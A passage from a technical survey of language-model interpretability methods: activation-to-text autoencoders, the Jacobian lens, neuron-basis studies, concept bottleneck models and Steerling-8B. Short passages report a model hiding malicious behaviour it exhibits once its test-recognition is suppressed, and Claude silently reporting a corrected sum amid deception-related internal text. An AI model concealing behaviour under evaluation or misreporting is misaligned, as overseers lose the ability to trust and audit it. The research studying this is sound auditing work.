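This may be partly because a few correct details contain most of the information. Even when Claude made things up, it usually quoted the final word of the passage correctly. An autoencoder trained only on the paragraph about that word reached 0.67, almost as high as the full version. False claims can also help the reconstructor if they vary consistently with the passage. Training tends to remove claims that don't vary. When the researchers added "Carthage must be destroyed" to every initial guess, it disappeared within 100 steps.

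The results are better for Claude Opus 4.6, a stronger model. Its autoencoder's text was accurate in 64% of claims about a passage's theme, 28% of those about named entities, and 24% of those about finer details. That autoencoder's reconstruction score was only 0.61, lower than either Qwen autoencoder's, so comparing reconstruction scores is a poor way to judge which text to believe.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found two better signs that a claim is true. A claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens, and deleting true claims damages reconstruction more than deleting false ones, though the second pattern is too noisy to judge individual claims. They recommend reading for themes and confirming anything important by another method. Their checks cover only claims about the input, which a person can compare with the passage. Auditors care most about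 what the model is thinking, and claims about that can't be checked against the passage.

The method is also impractical to run on every token of a long transcript, because it generates hundreds of tokens to describe one hidden state.

### The Jacobian lens and a shared workspace

A simpler way to put a hidden state into words is to use the model's own vocabulary. The logit lens, an older method, applies the model's output weights to a hidden state from the middle of the network as if that state came from the last layer. It works poorly in earlier layers because the layers in between change how the model encodes information. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, July 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, which corrects for those changes.

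Suppose someone slightly changes one number in a hidden state at layer ℓ. This will shift the numbers in the final hidden states at the same token and at later ones. The Jacobian is the table of all these rates of change. The researchers average it over many token positions in 1,000 prompts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), for t′ ≥ t

They then use this average in place of all the remaining layers:

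lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J_ℓ h))

where norm is the usual rescaling step and W holds the output weights. The result is a ranking of every token in the vocabulary. Averaging over many prompts matters because the aim is to find words the hidden state generally makes the model more likely to produce, at that moment or later, and not just words it will produce in this particular text.

When asked to count to five and introspect, Claude Sonnet 4.5 only counted. While it did, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", along with words like "thoughts" and "consciousness". In other prompts, the lens picked up a bug in code and a suspicious search result. Each label has a fairly definite meaning because it refers to a token's average effect on the output, but this doesn't guarantee that the concept plays that role in every context.

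In their main causal test, Gurnee and colleagues swap two concepts. Each token has its own direction in the lens. If a hidden state measures 5 along the "Texas" direction and 1 along the "California" direction, they exchange the two values and leave everything perpendicular to both directions unchanged. If later layers use these directions for reasoning, the model should continue as if the U.S. state were California.

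When they suppressed the contents of the lens more broadly, the model could still write fluently and understand its input, but it struggled with more complex internal reasoning. This suggests that the intervention didn't simply break the model, which would presumably have harmed its fluency as well. Suppressing signs that a model had recognised a test, such as "fake" and "fictional", could bring out malicious behaviour that it had otherwise concealed.

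Gurnee and colleagues compare this to global workspace theory, an account of the brain in which information becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning when it enters a small shared space that many processes can read. They argue that language models have something with a similar function, but they don't claim it has the same architecture, since the brain's version involves feedback loops that a transformer lacks within a single pass. They take no position on whether models have experiences.

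The lens has directions only for single tokens, so it misses many important concepts that take several tokens to express. In roughly the first third of the network, its output is mostly noise. The vocabulary has more tokens than a hidden state has dimensions, so the same state can be written as many different combinations of token directions. The researchers choose combinations with few directions, but the limit on how many is somewhat arbitrary. By October, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) had described an improved version, the J++ lens, which groups similar hidden states and largely discards the groups that give poor readings. It finds the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original.

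### The return to single neurons

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because single neurons seemed to mix too many concepts to be interpretable. Several groups argued in 2026 that this view was wrong, or at least exaggerated. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that explaining a model's behaviour takes no more neurons than autoencoder features, and that about 100 neurons were enough to control it on a grammar task.

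In October, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* went further. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped find one of the original examples of superposition, in which a car detector in a vision model appeared to spread across unrelated dog neurons. He now thinks he misread it, because no later part of the network recombines those signals to detect the car. In the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (a neuron's positive and negative activations count as separate poles) have one main job and roughly another 7% have two related jobs. He warns that these figures depend on how many weak activations are included and on what counts as one job, so they are best treated as rough.

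*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its feedforward blocks. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in those blocks raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. AI agents wrote descriptions of individual neurons. Using these descriptions, a judge model was 95% accurate at distinguishing passages that activated a neuron from random text. The descriptions could also be used to write new passages that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

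*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) studies what neurons do rather than what activates them. A neuron adds a fixed list of numbers, multiplied by its activation, to the model's hidden state. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one neuron responds both to a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and to one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The questions are unrelated, but the neuron adds "John" in both cases. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that changing a fact usually means changing many neurons, but that most of those neurons represent something related to the fact.

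This is consistent with the older finding that neurons respond to unrelated inputs, because such a neuron can still have a fairly clear effect. Shone and Dunlap interpret those effects with the Jacobian lens, though, so uncertainty about the lens makes the 1% figure somewhat uncertain too.

Clear neurons are also of limited help if there are too many for a person to read. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Goodfire's figure of 92.2% also left out a block that processes every token. With that block included, the same rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%.

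The practical results so far are mixed. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used neurons to detect harmful text without labelled training examples. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than trained classifiers. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

### Several explanations for one network

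Even if every part of a network has a readable description, other descriptions may fit just as well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There are several ways to compute it, such as checking that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true, or checking for "first but not second" and "second but not first" and accepting either. The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so the researchers could search every possible circuit, meaning a part of the network that computes XOR by itself.

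Researchers found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each, or more than 45,000 in all. Even a single neuron can have several interpretations. Suppose its activation is 0 when both inputs are false, 0.4 when only the second is true, 0.6 when only the first is true, and 1 when both are true. If activations above 0.2 count as "on", the neuron computes whether either input is true. With a cutoff of 0.5 it copies the first input, and with a cutoff of 0.8 it computes whether both are true.

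The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five.

Some of this is due to a lenient test. A circuit passes if it gives the right answers after the researchers delete the rest of the network. When a network has redundant parts, several circuits can pass even if the intact network relies on only one of them, or on all of them together. Méloux and colleagues suggest moving toward a stricter test that also requires an explanation of why the deleted parts don't matter. But they also ran a test that replaces internal values with those from other inputs, instead of deleting parts, and checks whether the network responds as a proposed algorithm predicts. They tried two different algorithms for XOR, and both passed perfectly, in a combined 159 places in the network.

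These results may also depend on XOR having only four possible inputs, which leaves a lot of room for alternative explanations. A language model has to handle far more inputs. Training the toy networks on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, but the decline was no longer significant beyond four tasks. A larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones still had at least 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. These experiments don't establish that large language models have the same problem, and nobody can list all the explanations of a large model to check.

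In a related case from a real language model, the two Qwen autoencoders rebuilt the same hidden states almost equally well from very different text. Reconstruction quality therefore couldn't determine which description was better, but comparing the text with the original passages could. An independent check like this, where one is available, can rule out some explanations.

Whether the remaining explanations matter depends on what an explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues note that predicting or controlling a model may not require a unique explanation. In one of Anthropic's tests, a rigged calculator returned 492 for a sum whose correct answer was 491. Claude Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, and the text from its hidden states referred to deception. The model might have planned to mislead the user, or it might have worked out 491 beforehand and only registered the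 mismatch as it answered. Both explanations predict the same output, but an auditor would need to know which one was right. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues favour the second, because the references to deception appeared only at the answer itself and a separate causal analysis found that the model had already computed 491.

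## Training a language model to predict through named concepts

If several explanations fit the same trained network, the problem may lie in the training, which rewards only good predictions, rather than in the explanations. Some researchers conclude that an explanation is reliable only if the model learned to predict using the parts the explanation mentions.

Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people making high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models instead of trying to explain black box models. Adebayo, who runs Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable models, applies this argument to language models in *Interpretable Intelligence* (2024). The essay compares explaining a finished model to reading tea leaves. One example is a transformer trained on Manhattan taxi rides, which gives nearly perfect directions but has an internal map with streets at impossible angles and flyovers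 crossing other roads. In another, fifteen methods for highlighting the important parts of a picture produce plausible highlights even for an image classifier whose last layer has random weights.

These examples show that a tool can't assume that a model has readable structure, but the swap from Texas to California is good evidence that ordinary training sometimes produces it. Madsen and colleagues, who also work at Guide Labs, make the more careful claim that post-hoc methods can succeed but standard training doesn't guarantee that they will.

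They also argue that two training runs can produce equally accurate models whose explanations contradict each other, so even a perfectly faithful explanation describes only the model that a particular run happened to produce. They propose choosing the list of concepts, the token that stands for a missing word, and the rule for adding up contributions before training, so that every run gives explanations in the same vocabulary. The explanations may still conflict, because two such models could credit the same answer to different concepts on the list.

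### Concepts between the input and the label

Koh and colleagues introduced the concept bottleneck model in 2020, for classification. It works in two stages:

input → concepts → label

A network first computes a value for each named concept, and a simple final layer predicts the label from those values alone. To identify the species of a bird in a photograph, for example, the network might score the picture for "red breast" and "hooked beak", and the final layer would take a weighted sum of the scores for each species. Each training picture must be labelled with the correct species and the concepts it contains. One loss penalises wrong concept values and another penalises wrong species predictions.

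The design makes errors easy to correct. If the network has mistaken a shadow for a hooked beak, a person can set the "hooked beak" value to zero and rerun the final layer. The drawback is that someone has to label every training example for every concept.

Researchers who built text classifiers on this pattern used language models to do the labelling. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) describes two such systems from 2023. In Text Bottleneck Models, GPT-4 in effect answers a question about each text, such as whether a restaurant review complains about the price, and its scores go directly into a weighted sum. C³M combines concepts from human annotators with concepts that ChatGPT proposes and labels. A smaller model then learns to predict these concepts, so classifying new texts doesn't require ChatGPT.

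A question and its answer are about as easy to read as an intermediate representation can be, and a reader can check the answer against the review. But the reader can't see how GPT-4 reached it. The method also requires many language model calls, because each text needs an answer for each concept. The Text Bottleneck experiments used only about 250 texts per dataset. Sun and colleagues calculate that labelling DBpedia, a set of 560,000 encyclopedia texts, for 476 concepts would take 266,560,000 calls.

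### Converting a pretrained classifier

Sun and colleagues avoid most of these calls. Their method, CB-LLM, adds a concept layer in five steps to a pretrained model such as RoBERTa, which turns a text into a list of numbers.

They begin by asking ChatGPT for concepts that would be typical of each class. One query per class is enough, and it gave them between 208 and 476 concepts per dataset. Next, a sentence-embedding model, which places texts with similar meanings close together, scores every text x against every concept c:

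score = E(c) · E(x)

Here E is the embedding, and the dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the products. Scoring the largest datasets took about 1.6 hours, while a language model needed 8.8 hours to label just 1,000 texts.

The third step corrects the scores by setting a concept's score to zero if it is negative or if the concept came from the list for a class other than the text's. The fourth step trains the pretrained model and the new concept layer together so that the layer's activations match the corrected scores. The final step sets negative activations to zero and fits a weighted sum that predicts the class, with a penalty that keeps most of the weights at or near zero. Negative activations are removed because a negative value for "overpriced" could mean either that the review doesn't mention prices or that it calls them low. A concept's contribution to a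 prediction is its activation multiplied by its weight.

The corrected version was 98.1% accurate on Yelp reviews, compared with 97.8% for an ordinary fine-tuned RoBERTa. On the other three datasets, it was slightly better or less than 0.6 points worse. Without the correction, accuracy was about 3.5 points lower on average.

However, the correction uses the text's correct class. If "overpriced" is on the list for negative reviews, a positive review that mentions high prices gets a score of zero for that concept. The concept layer therefore learns partly to predict the class, and some of the gain in accuracy may come from this rather than from detecting concepts better.

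A person can change a prediction by deleting a concept from the finished layer. In one of their examples, a reviewer loved the lobster tails but complained about the price, and the classifier classified the review as negative. When the researchers deleted "overpriced", "amazing flavors" and "generous portion sizes" dominated and the prediction became positive. Across the test set, the deletion changed 2,726 reviews from negative to positive. According to a separate model, 79% of those reviews did describe something as overpriced. For the rest, either that model missed the complaint or the "overpriced" variable was responding to something else.

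### Keeping concepts out of the side channel

A few hundred concepts aren't enough to predict a chatbot's next word, so for text generation Sun and colleagues put a second, unlabeled layer beside the concept layer. Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, passes its hidden state to both layers. A final linear layer combines their outputs into a logit for every token in the vocabulary.

The unlabelled layer is a side channel, and the model could learn to send everything through it. The concept "sport" would then light up correctly for sports news and have no effect on the text. Sun and colleagues try to prevent this with adversarial training, in which two parts of a system learn to work against each other. A small linear classifier tries to detect the concept from the side channel's output, while the side channel learns to make the classifier's guesses as uncertain as possible. Its loss is

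p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …

where the p's are the probabilities the classifier gives to the concepts. With two concepts, a confident guess of 0.9 and 0.1 gives −0.33, and an even split gives −0.69. Lower is better, so the side channel does best when the classifier can only toss a coin. The classifier has its own loss for wrong guesses, and the system discards it after training. The other losses reward correct concepts and correct next tokens, and penalise large weights from concepts to tokens.

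The classifier is linear, so the side channel could still contain information about a concept in a nonlinear form. But the layer that computes the logits is linear too, so the classifier tests for the kind of information that layer could most easily use.

The concepts were the classes of each dataset, such as world, sport, business and technology for AG News. To test whether the concepts affected the text, the researchers set one to 100 and the others to zero, let the model write without a prompt, and used another classifier to check whether the text matched that concept.

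| Share of texts that matched the chosen concept | SST2 | Yelp | AG News | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected by chance | 50% | 50% | 25% | 7% |
| Without adversarial training | 57% | 69% | 52% | 21% |
| With adversarial training | 82% | 95% | 85% | 76% |

Sun and colleagues describe the results without adversarial training as close to random. That is fair for SST2, a set of film reviews, but the AG News and DBpedia scores are two or three times chance level. The concepts therefore had some influence before adversarial training, which greatly increased it. Fluency hardly changed on three of the datasets, but on SST2, perplexity, which measures how poorly another language model predicts a text, nearly doubled.

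The researchers also built a chatbot whose four concepts were harmful requests, harmless requests, toxic replies and benign replies. It classified 99.96% of test requests correctly, and its replies followed the researchers' settings 91% of the time. The chatbot and the news generator each had only a handful of concepts, and both started from a model that had already learned its internal representations without those concepts.

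### Building a list of 33,732 concepts

Guide Labs announced Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, in February 2026, and Madsen and colleagues published the full technical report in June. They believe that concepts work best when they are present while the model's representations form, because later fine-tuning only rearranges existing representations.

A general language model needs a much longer list of concepts than a review classifier, and Madsen and colleagues found no suitable existing list. A dictionary of 40,000 single words left out ideas that take a phrase to express, and lists made for tasks such as sentiment analysis were too narrow. So the researchers built a system, Atlas, to derive a list from text like the model's training data.

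Atlas started with 6.6 million documents, including web pages, scientific papers, mathematics and code. It cut them at sentence boundaries into 44 million chunks, usually of about 150 tokens. Mistral-Small-3.1, an open language model, then gave each chunk 10 to 15 short tags. A passage about cartoon characters on a fishing trip, for example, got "anime", "storytelling", "lighthearted" and "fishing-techniques". The tags were meant to miss as little as possible, since later steps can merge duplicates but can't restore an idea that no tag mentions.

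This produced about 500 million tags, 14 million of them distinct. Atlas turned each distinct tag into an embedding and grouped the embeddings into 80,000 clusters, so that tags like "missing pet" and "missing dog" would end up together. Mistral rated how well the tags in each cluster belonged together, and Atlas dropped about 17,000 clusters that scored too low. Mistral then wrote a name and a one-sentence description for each remaining cluster. Repeatedly merging near-duplicates left about 33,600 concepts. The researchers added 126 more from fixed lists covering tone, references to demographic groups and topics relevant to alignment, for a total of 33,732.

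The training text contains about 11 billion chunks, too many for Mistral to tag, so Madsen and colleagues trained a much smaller model to assign concepts, using 2.3 million of the tagged chunks. Mistral rated both sets of assignments on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 means that a concept is moderately present. The original assignments averaged 3.50 and the small model's averaged 2.94. Steerling-8B learned from the small model's labels, so some of its training labels fit the text only loosely.

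Language models wrote the tags, named the concepts and scored the results, though people also rated a sample of the names. Science accounts for 38% of the concept list because the sampled text contained a lot of science.

### Splitting the hidden state

Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which learns by restoring masked tokens. It writes in blocks of 64 tokens that start fully masked, and it fills in each block gradually, in any order, using the text of the earlier blocks. Madsen and colleagues chose this design partly because a concept often takes a phrase to express, and the model can work on several words of the phrase together.

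For each token, 32 ordinary layers produce a hidden state h of 4,096 numbers. Most language models would multiply h by the output weights to get the logits. Steerling first splits it into three parts:

h = k̂ + û + ε

The first part, k̂, comes from the known concepts, whose names the researchers fixed before training. A small network uses h to compute a score z for each concept, and the sigmoid function 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns each score into an activation between 0 and 1. For instance, a score of 2.2 gives an activation of 0.9. Each concept also has an embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers that the model learns in training. To get k̂, the model multiplies each concept's embedding by that concept's activation and adds the results.

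The model computes û in the same way from 101,196 unknown concepts, three times as many as the known ones, which can represent patterns that Atlas missed. Their embeddings would take up about 414 million numbers, so the model stores them as the product of two smaller tables with about 27 million numbers in total. The last part, ε, is the residual, which contains whatever the concepts don't capture.

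People can name unknown concepts only after training. Adebayo reports one for British spelling, one for "you" in six languages and one for broken Unicode characters. Someone has to check these labels, so they need the same scrutiny as the labels of sparse autoencoder features. Unlike those features, Steerling's unknown concepts are part of the model itself rather than a second network.

### One logit by hand

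Suppose the model is filling in a masked token in a match report, and "goal" is one candidate. The numbers in this example are invented, and only two known concepts are active.

| Part of the hidden state | Calculation | Points added to the logit for "goal" |
|---|---|---|
| Football (known concept) | 0.9 × 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Finance (known concept) | 0.2 × −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Unknown concepts | already summed | 1.5 |
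| Residual | already summed | 0.4 |
| Total | | 3.6 |

The 0.9 is football's activation at this token. The 2.0 comes from multiplying football's embedding by the output weights for "goal". This number is fixed after training, so in every sentence, football adds 2.0 to the logit for "goal" per unit of activation. Finance slightly lowers the logit because its embedding points away from the output weights for "goal".

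If an editor sets football to zero, the logit falls from 3.6 to 1.8. "Goal" then becomes about six times less likely relative to any token whose logit stays the same, since e¹·⁸ is about 6. This prediction is exact and doesn't require rerunning the earlier layers. However, even if every label is correct, the known concepts account for only 1.7 of the 3.6 points in the original logit.

The editor also has to keep the residual fixed. The residual is defined as whatever the concepts don't account for, so recomputing it after the edit would raise its contribution from 0.4 to 2.2 and bring the logit back to 3.6.

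An exact sum is weak evidence that the concepts matter. The residual makes the three parts add up to h whatever the concepts are, even if their embeddings are random.

Madsen and colleagues tried removing the residual altogether from a smaller model, but it predicted text noticeably worse. They kept the residual and randomly deleted part of it during training, at a rate of 10% at first and 30% later, to discourage the model from relying on it. They also limited the later model to its 32 most active known concepts and 128 most active unknown ones at each token, so a person has at most 160 contributions to read instead of 135,000.

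### The four losses

Steerling-8B trains on the sum of four equally weighted losses. The language modelling loss trains the model to restore masked tokens. It applies to the output computed from the three parts, so the concepts have to be useful for predicting text.

The concept loss compares the known concepts with the labels from Atlas. Those labels describe whole chunks. They might record that a passage involves football without identifying the words responsible. The model therefore combines a concept's activations k₁, k₂, … at the masked tokens into one probability that the concept appears at least once:

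1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)(1 − k₃)…

Suppose a chunk has three masked tokens, and football's activations on them are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. The combined probability is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1, or about 0.93. The loss is then 0.07 if the label includes football and 2.63 if it doesn't.

Either one strong activation or many weak ones can satisfy this loss. For example, activations of 0.02 at 75 masked tokens would give a combined probability of 0.78. The chunk labels therefore only partly determine where in a passage the model places a concept. Later in training, Madsen and colleagues added about 400 million tokens of text with separate concept labels for each token. They wanted the model to learn to respond to steering, which adds a concept's embedding to its hidden states, and that training has to specify at which tokens the model should respond.

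The reconstruction loss trains the unknown concepts to represent the part of the hidden state that the known concepts don't. Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, (3, 1), and the embeddings of the labeled concepts added up to (2, 0.5). The unknown concepts should then add up to (1, 0.5), and the loss is the squared distance from that target. If they equal that target and the known concepts match the labels, the residual is zero.

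The unknown concepts could still duplicate the known ones. If one duplicated football, the model could keep writing about football after someone switched off the labelled football concept. To discourage this, the independence loss measures how much each number in k̂ rises and falls with each number in û across tokens, then sums the squares of these measurements. This loss changes only the unknown concepts.

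This serves much the same purpose as the adversarial classifier in CB-LLM, and it is similarly limited to linear relationships. If x is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, then x and x² have zero covariance, even though x determines x². Madsen and colleagues argue that linear independence is the right property because the model computes its logits linearly from the sum of the parts. That is a good argument for the logits, but it doesn't rule out a nonlinear overlap in what the two sets of concepts represent.

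The separation was also hard to maintain. The independence loss rose sharply in the last third of the main training run, as the model relied more on its own concept predictions and was trained on text with more of the tokens masked. Madsen and colleagues responded by adding a similar penalty between the residual and the known concepts.

### Feeding in the labels

At the start of training, the concept activations are little better than guesses. If the model had to predict the next words from them at this stage, the language modelling loss would also change them in whatever way improved those predictions. The activation for "football" might come to carry information about the author's writing style. Researchers call this leakage, and it means that a concept no longer quite matches its label.

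Koh and colleagues dealt with it by training the two stages separately. The final layer always received the correct concept values, so it had no chance to reshape them. Madsen and colleagues worried that a language model trained this way would be unprepared for real use, when it has only its own predictions to go on. They therefore phase the labels out. For a given training step, the model uses the labelled concepts in place of its predicted ones with a probability that starts at 100%, falls to 50% during the main training run and reaches zero in a later stage. (The "correct" values here are the Atlas labels, with whatever mistakes they contain.)

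The unknown concepts have no labels, so the model uses their reconstruction target instead, which is h minus the labelled concepts. At the start of training, the labelled concepts and this target add up to exactly h, so the output weights get the same input as in an ordinary language model. They can then learn to predict text before they have to rely on poor concept predictions.

Madsen and colleagues tested the schedule on a model with about 1.5 billion parameters in its main network. They let the probability of using labelled concepts fall to either 50% or zero, and had a language model rate, from 1 to 5, how well each concept's name matched the tokens it made most likely. The ratings reached about 3.7 when the probability fell to 50%, but stayed near 2.6 when it fell to zero. The two models predicted text equally well, so the language modelling loss alone would not have revealed that one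 of them had much less accurate concepts.

### Finding similar training text

Guide Labs also wants to show users where an output might have come from, so Steerling-8B searches its training text for similar passages. The small model that labelled the 11 billion chunks also produced an embedding of 1,024 numbers for each one, and these embeddings form a searchable index. To look up a passage Steerling has written, the system runs it through Steerling again and averages the model's hidden states, which gives 4,096 numbers. A small network then converts this average into the format of the index, and the search returns the chunks whose embeddings point in the most similar direction.

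The index has to be heavily compressed to be practical. Compression reduces each embedding from 4,096 bytes to 64, and the index still fills about 808 gigabytes. Madsen and colleagues checked the compression by searching for 1,000 chunks already in the index, and the right chunk was among the top ten results 96.8% of the time. This shows that the search works well, but it doesn't test whether the results have anything to do with why Steerling wrote a particular passage.

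Guide Labs said at the release that users could trace an output to the training data that "drove" it, but the technical report describes the retrieved text only as similar and makes no claim about causes. Establishing a cause would require showing that the output would have been different if the model had never seen the text, and the usual methods for estimating this require too much computation for a model of this size.

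The technical report also says that similarity scores are meaningful when they reflect the model's own representation, as they must if the search uses the same network that makes the predictions. The actual system compares passages in another model's embedding space, after a learned conversion, so its scores may not reflect Steerling's own representation. Users can still open the retrieved documents and check whether they support Steerling's output, which is useful even if the documents didn't influence it.

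### What the concepts don't explain

In the worked example, a reader can see exactly how football at 0.9 affects the logit for "goal", but not why football is at 0.9. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) lists Steerling-8B's operations in numbered steps, and the concepts first appear at step 8. The earlier steps are ordinary attention and feedforward operations, which the full model repeats through 32 layers.

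Those layers do most of the difficult computation. Like LIME's weighted sum, the final sum can't make "not" reverse the effect of "bad", so they have to combine the two words first and output something like praise. They also have to resolve pronouns, recall facts and do any reasoning the answer needs. None of these intermediate results has a label, and the four losses don't require the hidden states inside the stack to be readable.

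Madsen and colleagues acknowledge this limit, saying that their guarantee covers specific questions about the output and doesn't extend to every neuron or attention head. They can also trace an output to the words of the prompt, using integrated gradients with the mask token as the baseline. This shows which words mattered, but not how the layers processed them.

Suppose a model of this kind processes a loan application and activates the concept "fraud". An auditor could see how many points "fraud" added to the score for rejection, and the input credits might trace the activation to the applicant's address. The concept could have activated because the address doesn't match the bank records, or because the model learned to associate the neighbourhood with crime. To find out which, the auditor would have to study the lower layers with probes, sparse autoencoders or altered inputs, as with any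 other language model.

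## Structuring representations without a full list of concepts

Steerling-8B needed a list of 33,732 concepts, as well as labels for about 11 billion chunks of text, although an auditor may care about only a few of those concepts, such as fraud or deception. Some researchers therefore impose structure on part of the representation during training and let the model organise the rest. They either choose in advance where the representation will encode a few concepts, or they make the model compute with separate parts and interpret those parts afterwards.

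### Pulling one concept to a chosen direction

Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, decide where to place a concept before training. Like Madsen and colleagues, they want concepts in place early, because networks become harder to reorganise later in training. They also point out that only a small share of the millions of features researchers found in Claude 3 Sonnet relate to safety, so fixing the positions of a few concepts should leave a model free to learn everything else.

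The experiments use colours, not language. Each model is an autoencoder, a network that encodes its input as a few numbers and rebuilds the input from them. The input is a colour's red, green and blue values, and the encoding, z, has four or five numbers. The network rescales z to length 1, so colours differ only in the direction of z. The aim was to make z for pure red point along v = (1, 0, 0, 0).

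Training minimises the reconstruction error plus two other terms. One keeps colours from crowding together by raising the cosine similarity of each pair in a batch to the 100th power. A similarity of 0.99 then costs 0.37 and a similarity of 0.9 costs almost nothing, so only near-duplicates have to move apart. The other term applies only to examples labelled "red":

1 − z · v

This is 0 when z points along v and 1 when the two are perpendicular, so it pulls labelled examples towards the chosen direction. (Fraser and Wielopolski call the direction itself the anchor, but in the sense used so far the anchor is the label.)

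They deliberately made the labels few and unreliable. Pure red got its label only 8% of the time, and the chance fell quickly for other colours, to about 0.8% for an orange with half as much green as red. Each model's 96,064 training examples included about 83 labels, or 0.09%. But those examples were drawn repeatedly from only 512 colours, so the share of distinct colours that got a label was larger than 0.09%.

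### Suppressing a concept or deleting its weights

Once red has a known direction, suppressing it takes one subtraction while the model runs:

z′ = z − (z · v) v

For pure red, z is (1, 0, 0, 0) and z′ is all zeros, so the half of the network that rebuilds the colour gets no information about it. If it outputs middle grey, each of the three colour values is off by 0.5 and the average squared error is 0.25, compared with the actual error of 0.28.

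Suppression leaves the weights intact, so anyone who has the model can undo it. To remove red permanently, Fraser and Wielopolski zeroed the weights that write and read the first number in z. This also destroyed cyan, the opposite of red, because nothing had stopped the model from using negative values of that number for cyan. Suppression had spared cyan because it acts only on colours whose representations point towards red.

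They then built a version with five dimensions in z, the first reserved for red. Two extra terms push every colour, labelled or not, away from the first dimension and especially from its negative end. These terms are strong early in training and fade as the pull on labelled reds takes over. The researchers found no fixed balance between the terms that worked well. The table gives the increase in average squared error for the model they selected from each design.

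| Design and intervention | Red | Cyan | Lime, purple, greys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull only, suppression | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Pull only, deletion | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| Reserved dimension, suppression | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Reserved dimension, deletion | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

After deletion, the network rescales what remains of z to length 1, so red comes out as an arbitrary colour. Picking a colour at random would give an expected error of 1/3, close to the observed 0.34.

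A selective intervention should also damage orange less than red and leave green alone. Fraser and Wielopolski measured this with R², the share of the variation in error across colours explained by similarity to red. They trained 60 models of each design from different random starting points. Suppression in the pull-only design scored 0.95 ± 0.02, and the selected model reached 0.99. Deletion with a reserved dimension scored 0.86 ± 0.15, and the selected model reached 0.98. Suppression therefore worked about equally well from every starting point, while the results of deletion varied considerably. Training 60 tiny autoencoders and keeping the best is easy, but doing the same with a large language model would be too expensive.

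These are toy networks, and a concept like deception has much less definite boundaries than red. z0u's *SCA2* describes a follow-up project that uses a small transformer to complete sums such as "red + blue = purple". The project has placed red along a chosen direction using labels on about 0.12% of the training lines, and accuracy stayed within 0.02 of an ordinary model's. However, each label covers a whole equation, so at first the pull also moved the hidden states at "+" and "=" towards red. Concentrating the pull on the tokens already closest to the chosen direction reduced this problem. The project has not yet shown that suppressing or deleting red works in the transformer, and it plans to test language models later.

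### Flags at fixed positions

In *Efficient Representations are Controllable Representations*, Ye and Cui (2026) used Phi-3-Mini, an open language model with 3.8 billion parameters. They reserved 16 of the 3,072 numbers in each hidden state as flags for five topics: dogs, cats, animals, food and programming. Each flag uses one to four neighbouring numbers, which should be high when its topic is needed for the text the model is writing and near zero otherwise.

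They fine-tuned the whole model on about 100 million tokens of synthetic text. At first they wrote the correct flag values into every layer, so that the model could learn to use the flags before it had to produce them. Then they stopped supplying the values and added a gradually increasing penalty on the squared difference between each flag and its correct value. The labels reflect what a text requires the model to know, regardless of its wording. For example, a prompt about the world's most popular domestic pet counts as "dogs" even though the word doesn't appear.

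The model learned to set the flags reliably from layer 5 onward. But the penalty only trains the model to write the flags, so it could have kept its own representation of dogs in the other 3,056 numbers and ignored the flags. To check whether the model used the flags, Ye and Cui overwrote them in every layer and asked for a funny story. With the flags unchanged, the model began a story about an inventor who wants to translate the language of birds. With "animals" and "dogs" on, it wrote about a dog called Rover who hides toys. With "animals" on and "dogs" off, it wrote about an owl and a squirrel. With "programming", "animals" and "dogs" all on, it wrote about a dog who writes code to automate his walks.

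Ye and Cui attribute this to efficiency. A hidden state has limited room, and if a dependable flag already represents "dogs", a second copy takes up room that could help predict text in other ways. Training therefore gradually removes the copy, and the model comes to rely on the flag. Reserving room made prediction worse, which fits this account. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 11.04 to 11.16 with 16 reserved numbers and to 12.22 with 128.

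The model may have come to depend on the flags for another reason, though. While the researchers were supplying them, the flags could reveal what the rest of a text would be about, which helps to predict the next word whatever the model's capacity. The efficiency argument would be more convincing if the model also came to depend on flags that gave it no new information. The steering results are mainly sample stories rather than a success rate over many prompts, so they show that the flags can control a story's topic, but not how often this works.

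### Codebooks and word senses

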